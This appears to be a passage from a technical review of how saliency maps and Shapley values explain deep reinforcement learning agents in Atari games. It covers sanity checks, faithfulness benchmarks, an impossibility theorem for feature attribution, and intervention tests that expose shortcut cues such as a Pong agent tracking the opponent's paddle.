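In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. The value map was fairly inactive until the agent started to tunnel, although the researchers had expected likely tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Twenty frames after tunnelling began, the map highlighted the far left of the wall, and it kept highlighting it for the next 70 frames. Later researchers tested this account of tunnelling by altering the wall itself.

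Greydanus and colleagues also examined agents that played badly. Some of their partly trained Ms Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors they had cleared but not to the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that the agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. A map can be useful even if its interpretation is uncertain, because it can suggest something to check independently.

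These accounts come from researchers watching videos and describing what stood out. The hint-pixel experiment, in which some agents could read an expert's move from the top of the frame, was a stronger test because the researchers had put the shortcut there themselves. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps. It was also a fairly easy case, because the hint stayed in one place and directly encoded the expert's preferred action, whereas a shortcut in an ordinary game may be a relation between several moving objects.

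The 31 students who judged these agents also said what information they thought each one used. After the plain videos, 67.7 per cent said the agent with the hints mainly used the ball, and after the videos with saliency maps, the same percentage said it used the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9 to 32.3 per cent, probably because the maps showed that agent responding to several objects. All the students saw the plain videos first, so seeing the agents a second time may account for some of the change.

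### An agent with memory

The Pong result has a second possible explanation, because the blur altered only the latest frame and the agent could retain information from earlier ones. Low saliency on the ball could mean that the agent was playing a fixed routine, or that it was tracking the ball closely and had already predicted its position.

The toy Pong game shows how large this effect can be. Let m be the side on which the agent remembers the ball, +1 for above and −1 for below, and let b be the side shown in the current frame. Suppose the logit for "up" is

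1.98m + 0.22b

and the logit for "down" is 0. When the ball is high, the logit for "up" is 2.2, as before. Hiding the ball in the current frame sets b to 0 but leaves m at +1, so the logit falls by only 0.22 and the squared score is 0.024. For an agent without memory that uses only the current ball position, the logit falls by 2.2 and the score is 2.42. The second score is 100 times the first, although both agents rely entirely on the ball.

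The experiment that shrank the memory's values does not show whether the agent tracks the ball or plays a fixed routine, because the agent may be sensitive to any change just before it hits the ball. A better test would be to hide the ball in every frame from the start of the rally. An agent playing a fixed routine should carry on much as before, while one that tracks the ball should miss it. But a long run of frames without a ball is unfamiliar to the agent, so a useful second test would be to move the ball to a new position in the game and let play continue. The problem is smaller for a DQN that receives the last four frames as a single input, because the experimenter can alter all four together.

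### Checking the scores

Huber and colleagues compared five methods on DQN agents that play Ms Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. Three of the methods were covering patches with a plain colour, blurring with the squared score, and SARFA. The other two, RISE and LIME, combine many perturbations. RISE covers the frame with thousands of random masks and averages the results. LIME hides groups of similar pixels in different combinations and fits a simple model to the agent's responses.

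Their first test was a sanity check that other researchers had developed for image classifiers. They replaced the network's learned weights with random values, one layer at a time, starting from the output layer, and drew a new map after each step. A map that reflects what the agent learned should change a lot.

Most of the maps changed when the researchers randomised the output layer, but those based on the blur and the squared score changed little. To find out why, the researchers varied the perturbation and the score separately. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. Keeping the blur but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more strongly on the learned weights, so the weakness was in the score rather than the perturbation.

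Huber and colleagues think the squared score picks up a general disturbance across all the outputs. A calculation supports this. If a blur changes the last hidden layer by Δh, the outputs change by WΔh, where W is the matrix of output weights. With many actions, the squared length of WΔh tends to be large wherever Δh is large, even if W is random. The change in a single action's output also depends on how Δh lines up with that action's weights.

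One measure of similarity also remained high for LIME after randomisation. Huber and colleagues attribute this mainly to the hard edges between LIME's groups of pixels, which stay in the same place whatever the agent has learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* shows why the size of the change under randomisation matters too. On average, perturbing the top-ranked location flipped the decisions of trained networks more often than those of networks with random weights, but only about 1.7 times as often for one type of network. The paper concludes that part of that network's saliency came from its architecture and not from training.

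The benchmark's second test covers a frame and then uncovers its pixels, starting with the highest-ranked. Huber and colleagues ran it separately for the chosen action's value and for its advantage. The table gives the average scores when the cover was black and both methods used black perturbations. Higher scores mean the output recovered faster.

| Game | Value: patches | Value: SARFA | Value: random map | Advantage: patches | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: random map |
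|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

In all four games, patches did better than SARFA on value but worse on advantage. In Ms Pac-Man, for example, the score display is a good clue to how well the game is going but is not needed to choose a move. Huber and colleagues never saw SARFA highlight it, while the other methods often did.

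LIME did best in Breakout on both measures. With random noise as the cover, no method was good at identifying what mattered for the advantage, and in Frostbite and Space Invaders random maps did better than all five methods. These results probably overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and picked ones that did well on the same kind of test. They did, however, choose only from settings that took no more than three seconds per map.

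Research from 2026 suggests that such tests remain hard to interpret. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast scans, lists the size of the altered regions, the replacement values and the choice of output among the things that affect the result. In the vehicle-routing study, three ways of ranking locations had flip rates within 0.02 of one another but highlighted different kinds of features. Two maps can therefore pass a test equally well and support different explanations of the agent's behavior. Saliency methods can also agree, however. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* repeated its main comparisons between Atari agents with three other saliency methods and got the same pattern.

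None of these tests has an independent record of what the agent used. Maier and colleagues have built a version of the Atari console in which every operation is known and gradient methods can trace a pixel back to the memory that produced it. It matches the reference emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers could use it to check whether an explanation method recovers a known mechanism, but that mechanism is part of the console, so a method that succeeds there could still fail on a trained network.

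The scores described so far all compare the agent's outputs at a single moment. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) instead ranks parts of a robot's input by how much they affect whether the robot completes its task. To check the rankings, the researchers replaced the top-ranked parts and reran the robot from the same starting state. Rankings based on task outcomes identified the inputs needed for success better than rankings based on the immediate change in action. This is partly expected, because the check also measured task success. But the immediate change may also be a poor guide to success, since the robot can correct a large change in one movement a moment later, or a small error can build up.

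## Combining scores across features, states and training

A driving agent brakes if either its camera or its radar detects an obstacle. When both detect one, an experimenter can remove either signal and the agent will still brake because of the other. A method that removes one feature at a time therefore gives both sensors a score of 0, although the agent would not have braked if both signals had been removed.

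One remedy is to reveal the sensors one at a time and credit each with the change in the probability of braking when it is revealed. The first sensor revealed raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each sensor comes first in half of the possible orders, so its average contribution, called its Shapley value, is 1/2.

The table compares this agent with one that brakes only if both sensors report an obstacle.

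| | Brakes if either reports | Brakes only if both report |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking, no sensor working | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of braking, one sensor working | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of braking, both sensors working | 1 | 1 |
| Score from removing one sensor | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each sensor | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same, but if the camera failed, one agent would still brake and the other would drive on. Any agent that treats the two sensors alike gets these values, provided it always brakes when it has both reports and never brakes when it has neither. If a single report makes it brake with probability q, a sensor contributes q when it is added first and 1 − q when it is added second, and these average to 1/2 whatever q is.

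A further number can recover the difference. Let v be the probability of braking with a given set of working sensors. The interaction between the sensors is

v(camera and radar) − v(camera) − v(radar) + v(neither)

This value is −1 for the agent that needs a report from either sensor and +1 for the agent that needs reports from both. A negative value means either sensor can replace the other, and a positive value means they work together. With 16 features there are 120 pairs to check, and checking pairs still misses effects that need three features at once.

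### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. For n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C that leaves out feature i, |C| is the number of features in the set, and v(C) is the agent's output when it knows only those features. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in C come before i. The second is the change in output when feature i is added to C.

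*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the formula with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, so any two parties together have a majority. A party gives the coalition its majority only when it is the second to join, which happens in a third of the possible joining orders. All three parties therefore have a Shapley value of 1/3, despite their different sizes.

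Four axioms single out this rule:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- Linearity: the values for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's values.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Nullity: a feature that never adds anything gets 0.

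Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry as Beechey and colleagues state the axioms, although they write that it does. Dividing the total equally among all features satisfies those three axioms but gives an unused feature the same credit as any other.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

To apply the formula to an agent, an experimenter has to choose which output v measures. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, objected that earlier researchers had applied the formula to policies and value estimates without working out what the results meant. In one of their small grids, the best action is North in every square, so knowing the agent's position can't change what it does or how much reward it collects. Yet when v measures the estimated value of moving North, the vertical coordinate gets a score of −0.5 in one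 square, because it reveals that the agent is still far from the goal.

SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) now has three targets: behaviour, the probability of an action; outcome, the average return the agent actually gets; and prediction, an estimate of that return. For behaviour and prediction, it treats features as unknown by averaging over the states the agent visits that share the known features, weighting each state by how often the agent is in it (the steady-state distribution).

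Measuring how features affect outcomes takes an extra step because losing information changes what the agent does. SVERL gives the agent partial information whenever it is in the state under study and full information everywhere else. Any loss of return then comes from decisions made in that one state.

One of the gridworlds in the 2025 paper has five squares. The agent starts in square 1 or 2 with equal probability, loses 1 point for each action and gains 10 on reaching the goal. It should go East in square 1 and North in squares 2, 3 and 4. It spends 1/7 of its time in square 1 and 2/7 in each of squares 2, 3 and 4. The horizontal coordinate x distinguishes square 1 from the rest, but the vertical coordinate y is the same in squares 1 and 2.

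Beechey and colleagues calculate the expected returns for square 1. The other two rows of this table follow from their definitions if the value estimates are accurate.

| Explained in square 1 | Neither known | x known | y known | Both known | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of going East | 0.14 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Expected return | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
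| Predicted return | 7.71 | 6 | 6.67 | 6 | −1.19 | −0.52 |

When the agent knows only y, it goes East with probability 1/3. If it goes North from square 1, it stays there and loses a point. It therefore needs three attempts on average to leave the square, instead of one, and its return falls from 6 to 4.

The coordinate x has a positive value for the outcome because it helps the agent choose well, and a negative value for the prediction because it shows that the agent is in the worst square. Someone who read the bottom row as an explanation of performance would wrongly conclude that knowing x harms the agent.

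Information can also lower the expected return. In square 2, North is the right choice, and an agent that knows neither coordinate goes North with probability 6/7. If it learns only y, it can't rule out square 1, and the probability falls to 2/3. Averaged over both orders of learning the coordinates, y has a value of −0.17 for the expected return and x a value of 0.33.

It is easy to come up with a plausible explanation for such numbers. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of the two coordinates in a taxi example. They corrected the error in 2025 and noted that their discussion had considered only some of the feature combinations. They recommend treating an interpretation of Shapley values as a hypothesis to test.

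### Credit for cues that agree

Averaging over states that share the known features has an awkward consequence when features go together. In the toy Pong game, the ball and the opponent's paddle always agree in training. When both are high, the average probability of moving up is therefore 0.9 whichever one the agent knows. With neither known, it is 0.5. Each cue therefore gets

½[(0.9 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.9)] = 0.2

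These values are the same for the agent that uses only the ball and the agent that uses only the opponent's paddle. They measure what each cue reveals about the agent's action, and a cue can be informative even if the agent doesn't use it.

The alternative is to draw the unknown features independently of the known ones. The ball-using agent then gets 0.4 for the ball and 0 for the opponent's paddle, and the paddle-using agent gets the reverse. This separates the agents, but it requires giving them combinations of feature values that never occurred in training.

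Beechey and colleagues mainly use the first method because an agent's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They also argue that trained networks tend to use every available feature to some degree, so guaranteeing a score of 0 for unused features has little practical value. But independent replacement is more useful for detecting a shortcut because it makes the cues conflict.

### Approximating the values

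Exact Shapley values require an output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The 2025 paper includes an example using Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 board. The 16 squares give 65,536 subsets, and the game has about 175,000 states. Beechey and colleagues describe this as near the limit for exact calculation. By comparison, an Atari frame has thousands of pixels.

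*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the long sums with trained networks, a method called FastSVERL. To explain behaviour, one network receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities for the full state. States that differ only in the masked features give this network the same input, so its best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is v(C) in the formula.

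Another network learns to output the Shapley values of all features at once. Training pushes the sum of the values in each of many random subsets C towards v(C) − v(none). A final correction divides the remaining error equally among the features, so that the values add up as the efficiency axiom requires.

The masked features take a placeholder value that never occurs in the game. This does little harm here because the network that receives the placeholder was trained on it, and the agent stays unchanged. It would be a poor way to test the agent itself, for the reasons Hase and colleagues gave about unfamiliar inputs.

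Beechey and Şimşek prove that the method recovers the exact values if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution, which isn't guaranteed in practice. The correction makes the values add up to the right total even when the total is divided wrongly among the features, so a correct total isn't evidence of a good approximation.

### A theorem about complete and linear scores

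Efficiency and linearity also limit what a user can infer from the scores, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). They use "complete" for a method that satisfies the efficiency axiom, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output for one input and the average output over a set of baseline inputs. Shapley values are complete and linear, and so are integrated gradients, a method that adds up slopes along a path from a baseline input.

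The theorem concerns a user who sees the scores for one input and wants to know how the model's output would change if a feature moved away from its current value, for example whether the output would rise or fall. Any rule for turning the scores into a yes or no can guarantee some rate of correct answers when the truth is yes and some rate when the truth is no. If the class of models is sufficiently rich, a condition neural networks easily satisfy, these two rates cannot add up to more than 1, which is also the total for tossing a coin.

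An example with one feature shows why. Two driving agents see only the distance to the car ahead. The four distances below are equally common in the baseline data.

| Distance | Agent A brakes | Agent B brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 10 m | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 15 m | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 20 m | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At 10 metres, completeness requires a distance score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for both agents. Yet if the car ahead comes closer, agent A becomes more likely to brake and agent B less likely. The score is only the difference between the present output and the average, and a flexible model can have any slope at the present input without changing that average, because its outputs at other inputs can compensate.

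The theorem rules out a guarantee across the whole class of models, but the scores may still be informative for some trained networks. For instance, a user who knows that the model is linear can work out the slope from the score at a known distance from the average. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack either property, such as the squared logit change or SARFA, though that is no evidence that they do better.

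It also doesn't affect direct tests. Querying each agent once for its braking probability at 5 metres settles the question. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that users should first define what they want to know, and can then often do better by running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that question.

### Averaging over states

Explaining one state at a time produces far more numbers than anyone can read, so researchers average them. But positive and negative values can cancel, as the changes of +0.4 and −0.4 did in the earlier Pong example. In SVERL's explanations of behaviour, a feature's contribution to the probability of an action provably always averages to 0 over the steady-state distribution.

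For any set C of known features, v(C) is an average of the action's probability over the states that share those features. Averaging v(C) over all the states the agent visits therefore gives the action's overall probability, whichever features are in C. A contribution is the difference between two such values, so its average over those states is zero.

If the ball is high half the time and an agent moves up exactly when it is high, the ball contributes +1/2 in half of the states and −1/2 in the rest. These contributions average 0, but their absolute values average 1/2.

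The same theorem applies to predictions but not to outcomes, whose baseline is the return from the state under study rather than an average over states. Beechey and colleagues leave open what an average outcome contribution means.

A ranking of features by their mean signed contribution to behaviour would therefore reflect only estimation error, or a sample of states that differs from the agent's own experience. The theorem can still be used to check software, since contributions from the agent's ordinary play should average close to 0.

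Averaging scores without their signs creates a different problem, because random errors no longer cancel. If a feature has no influence but each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean absolute score will be about 0.08. An experimenter can judge such a figure by comparing it with the score of a feature the agent cannot use, such as a random number added to its input before training.

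Mean size also undervalues features that matter in only a few states. An emergency signal that contributes 1/2 in one state out of a hundred, and nothing otherwise, has a mean size of 0.005. A feature that contributes 0.02 in every state would have a mean size four times as large. To see what the signal does, the experimenter should average separately over the states in which it is on.

### Which states and how many agents

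An average score can depend on which states are sampled, even if every individual score is correct. States from the agent's own play show what matters in ordinary use, but they change as the agent learns. A fixed set of states makes stages of training comparable, but it includes some states that a given agent would rarely visit.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares these options on the Atari game Breakout. Its fixed set contains 50 inputs from ten untrained and ten trained agents. For two of the four algorithms, the amount of saliency on the ball and bricks at some points in training differed between the fixed set and fresh inputs collected at each stage, but the overall course and the final results were similar. Both kinds of set leave out inputs in which objects overlap or one is missing, so the averages don't cover moments such as when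 an enemy disappears.

Testing more states cannot make up for testing too few agents, since agents from separate training runs may rely on different cues. A thousand frames from each of three agents give a precise description of those three, but the experimenter still has only three examples of what the training procedure produces.

The width of a confidence interval shows the difference. Suppose a feature's average score is roughly normally distributed across trained agents, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 95 per cent interval for the mean over all agents the training procedure might produce is then as follows:

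| Agents trained | Interval around the mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.25 |
| 10 | ±0.07 |
| 50 | ±0.03 |

With three agents, a mean score of 0.2 would be compatible with no effect. Many graphs of training show a band of one standard deviation instead of a confidence interval. The band reflects how much the agents differ and doesn't narrow as the experimenter trains more of them.

### Following attention through training

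With object-level summaries, researchers can ask when an agent begins to rely on a feature. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) did this in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, using three versions of Pong: the ordinary game, one with a second ball that brought no reward, and one in which the second ball brought a reward of +1 when the agent hit it and −1 when the agent missed.

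The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works back from the network's output without altering the observation. At each layer it divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, until every pixel has a share. Beylier and colleagues applied it to 150 frames and averaged the relevance of the pixels in each object to get a profile they call hierarchical attention. Unlike the response summaries described so far, this profile comes from the network's internal calculations, so it needs a separate test of behaviour.

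A second measure, combinatorial attention, records which objects are relevant to the same internal unit. In all three versions, the units mostly covered the balls alone, the balls with the agent's paddle, or the balls with the opponent's paddle. This gives some information about relations that single-object scores miss, but it can't show how a unit combines the objects. Two objects can both be relevant to a unit whether it requires both or either one is enough.

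For the behavioural test, the researchers generated 100 pairs of ball paths in which the two balls reached the agent's side at the same moment but too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Across 50 trained agents for each version, relative attention to the two balls matched how often the agents went for each one. Agents trained with an unrewarded ball paid more attention to the rewarded one, but still attended to the unrewarded one and sometimes went for it. Agents rewarded for both balls slightly preferred the extra ball.

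*Attention Trajectories* repeats this experiment with more checks and a slightly different profile, which adds up the relevance of an object's pixels instead of averaging it, so large objects can score highly because of their size. The researchers tracked ten agents for each version during training. Attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the moving balls, the opponent's paddle and finally the agent's own paddle. The rise in attention to the agent's own paddle coincided with better play, as it had in the 2024 study. This timing suggests a link, but doesn't show whether attending to the paddle improved play or better play made the paddle's position more useful.

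Part of such a profile can exist before training. When the researchers doubled the ball's size, even untrained agents gave it substantially more attention. The change from the untrained network's score is therefore a fairer measure of training's effect than the final score alone.

### Reward design and unintended strategies

The clearest numerical result comes from comparing the final profiles of 50 agents from each of the two versions with an extra ball. The researchers used a statistic R that is 0 when the groups are indistinguishable and 1 when they are completely separate. R was 0.97, with p = 0.01. They obtained the p-value by shuffling the group labels 99 times, so 0.01 is the smallest value the test could have given.

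In a ball-choice test with 20 agents for each version, the agents again most often chose the ball that had received more attention. Training new agents with the balls' colours swapped left the pattern of attention much the same, so a simple preference for the brighter ball is unlikely to explain it.

*Attention Trajectories* attributes the difference between the groups to reward, but the games also differ in how the extra ball moves. The ball passes through the opponent's paddle when it brings reward and bounces off when it doesn't. The results show that the game version affects what agents learn to use, but they don't fully separate the effect of reward from that of movement.

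The study calls the continued attention to the unrewarded ball a misallocation and an unintended strategy, but the agent could be using that ball to help locate the rewarded one. The two balls start together and move in the same horizontal direction but in opposite vertical directions, so each ball's height indicates the other's until one of them reaches a paddle. The agent could then make mistakes in the choice test, where that relation may no longer hold. An experimenter could test this explanation by starting the balls at unrelated angles during training and checking whether the attention disappears.

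Reward design also seemed to affect what an agent attended to when it used a simulated arm and a joystick to park a toy car. Early in training, when most of the reward came from moving the arm towards the joystick, attention to the body's own position signals increased. Vision became more important later, as the reward came to depend on parking the car. The number of agents for this task is three in the text but ten in the caption of the main graph, so it is hard to judge how precise the curves are.

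In another task, the arm pressed whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The buttons never moved, and the agents relied more on body position than on vision. Ten agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres paid more attention to the buttons than ten agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009). A repeat with gradient maps found a difference in the same direction but was inconclusive.

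The study suggests that the agents with fixed buttons had overfitted to a redundant cue. However, those agents scored 76.4 on average, while the agents with moving buttons scored −4.5, so the study compares agents that had learned the task with agents that were doing badly. Moving the buttons for the agents trained on fixed ones would be a more direct test.

The Breakout results include a direct test of this. The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, DQN and its variant QR-DQN, which learn from stored experience, gave about 60 per cent of their attention to the bricks. A2C and PPO, which learn from fresh experience, gave about 20 per cent. Changing the bricks' colour nearly eliminated the reward of the DQN and QR-DQN agents but barely affected that of the A2C and PPO agents. Altering the score display or the wall had no measurable effect on any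 agent's reward.

The researchers suspected that the store of past experience was responsible. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25 to 60 per cent with larger stores, and DQN agents with small stores coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and these comparisons used only three agents per setting.

The study's checks with other saliency methods supported its main comparisons but also showed a limitation of the profiles. In the Pong games, the gradient and blur methods placed more than 60 per cent of their saliency on the background, which an ordinary profile leaves out. A profile can therefore show an agent dividing its attention between ball and paddles when most of the measured response is to the background. The blur check also scored changes in the network's last hidden layer, some of which may never affect the agent's choice of action.

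## Testing explanations by changing the game

Researchers who publish a saliency map usually add an explanation of what the agent is doing. If the map highlights a gap in the Breakout wall, for example, they may conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for such claims and found 46, in 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers treated the salient region as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Three of the claims had further experimental support.

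| Type of map | Claims | With an explanation | With a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes (Jacobian) | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation, such as blurring | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Removed objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention layers in the network | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Annasamy and Sycara ran two of the three experiments. They suspected that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders they inverted a triangular formation of ships, and the agent failed to clear the ships because it kept shooting from the left as before. In the third experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its submarine ran low on oxygen. They watched further games and found that suffocation was the main cause of death.

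Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no obvious observation could show this to be false.

### From a map to a prediction

Their remedy is to write each claim in a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the Breakout claim, X is the bricks, R is the ability to recognise a partly complete tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Only X comes from the map, and R and B are conjectures. If they are correct, the agent should respond to a tunnel wherever it is, including in games it has not played.

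Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind on agents that played Breakout and Amidar, a game in which the player covers the segments of a grid while avoiding enemies. They changed the game's state using ToyBox, an editable reimplementation of Atari games, so the game drew each altered frame. They made three saliency maps for each altered state, using gradients, blurs and object removal, and measured an object's saliency as the average within a box around it. They trained the agents only with A2C, and call that choice arbitrary because they were testing a way of explaining agents. The results therefore show how such explanations can fail, but not how often they would fail for other agents.

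### The tunnel in Breakout

In the original frame, saliency was high on the tunnel. The researchers slid the whole brick pattern sideways, moving the tunnel but keeping it intact. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern still did not return. Mirroring the scene, with or without the ball and paddle, gave the same result.

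Atrey and colleagues conclude that location confounds the link between tunnels and saliency. The agent had probably dug most of its tunnels in one part of the wall, so a response to that part of the screen would look like a response to tunnels. Their evidence is a set of example maps, without a statistical summary.

The general claim that the agent aims at tunnels fails this test, but a narrower claim might pass, for instance that the agent aims at a tunnel in the place where it usually digs. The researchers compared saliency and did not report where the agent sent the ball, so the case study did not measure the behaviour B. A direct test would let play continue from the altered wall and count how often the ball enters the gap.

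### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, saliency was nearly always high on the player's character and often just as high on the displayed score. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could learn which move follows each score. The hypothesis was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. The researchers altered the display in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 at intervals of 5 to 20 steps.
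- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and counted down.

They then tracked reward and saliency over the first 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. All four changes affected the reward to varying degrees, usually by causing the agent to die early. Saliency on the display was nearly the same over time as in the unaltered game.

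In the toy Pong game, hiding the opponent's paddle shifts the paddle-using agent's probability of moving up by 0.4 whether or not that paddle agrees with the ball, even though the agent plays well when they agree and badly when they don't. Saliency measures how strongly the output depends on a cue, and an agent can depend just as strongly on a misleading cue as on a useful one.

The researchers also correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. For the object maps, the four correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. According to the paper's text, only one of them is significant, but according to its appendix, three are. The relationship is weak in either case, since even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variance. The p-values also match a calculation that treats 1,000 successive steps as independent, which makes the correlations look more certain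 than they are. Part of the correlation may come from the analysis itself, because after a death the researchers set saliency to zero and held the reward at its last value.

The map correctly showed that the agent depended on the display, since changing the display made the agent play worse. This result fits the hypothesis that the agent used the score to choose its route, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that unfamiliar combinations of score and board disrupted the network.

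### Near and distant enemies

The third hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. Atrey and colleagues first measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer or farther away. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency for each enemy. A negative number means nearer enemies tended to be more salient.

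| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, ordinary play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

(For enemy 2, the paper prints −0.298 in the first column, but the accompanying p-value of 0.35 fits a correlation of −0.03.)

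Moving an enemy had almost no effect on its saliency in the object maps and none in the slope maps. Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence that viewers had seen a pattern where none existed, and they report no correlation for any of the three types of map.

The researchers' own figures for blur maps are less clear-cut. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were near the player, and none of the five correlations is at all likely to be due to chance. Anyone who got that impression from blur maps had therefore noticed a real pattern. But when the researchers moved the enemies, only the first enemy still showed a detectable correlation between salience and distance, and it was weak. Distance itself was probably not the main cause. The pattern may be due to something that tends to accompany a near enemy in ordinary play, such as the player's position on the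 board.

The tests with moved enemies were also fairly small. The published correlations and p-values imply roughly 110 to 160 measurements for most enemies, so the tests could have missed a correlation of 0.1. Even a true correlation of zero would not mean that the agent ignores enemies. An agent could avoid enemies by turning back whenever it sees one in its corridor, and its response would not vary with the enemy's distance.

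Atrey and colleagues conclude from the three cases that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. An experimenter can use a map to choose which objects to alter, as with the score display, or to support a claim that the output depends on certain pixels, within the limits of the perturbation. Claims about what the agent has learned need a further experiment, although records of ordinary play can sometimes rule a claim out first. If two quantities are not associated in those records, a causal link between them is unlikely, and the experimenter can skip the intervention.

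### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues' deep agents played Pong well, and importance maps for agents trained with either PPO or DQN highlighted the ball and both paddles. A viewer would naturally assume from these maps that the agents watched the ball and used the paddles to plan their shots.

The first sign of a problem came from an agent that receives a list of objects instead of pixels. It calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and chooses its action with a decision tree that people can read. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found that the opponent's program follows the ball with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on an Atari screen, so the paddle may be the more dependable cue.

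This led the researchers to hide the opponent from the deep agents, which reduced them to random play even though the opponent played as before. They also built a version in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, report that PPO agents' average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 in this version.

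Freezing the opponent is a better test than making it invisible, because an invisible opponent produces a picture that never occurs in training. Freezing it keeps every object on the screen and breaks only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball. Setting the two cues against each other in the toy game serves the same purpose.

The importance maps could not show that the agents got the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Marking the ball was not a mistake, though, since an agent might use it for something else, such as timing.

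Delfosse and colleagues repaired the fault in the agents with readable rules by deleting the opponent from the list of objects before training. These agents still learned to play Pong well, which shows that an agent can do so without knowing the opponent's position. They won by returning steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach. As expected, they played equally well when the opponent was invisible, because they never received its position anyway.

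### Making games easier

The frozen opponent comes from HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari's developers worked out which memory cells control which objects, and their software overwrites those cells during play. They had to choose the cells carefully. Pong, for example, stores the opponent's position in two cells, and if the software changes the wrong one, the game restores the old value at the next step.

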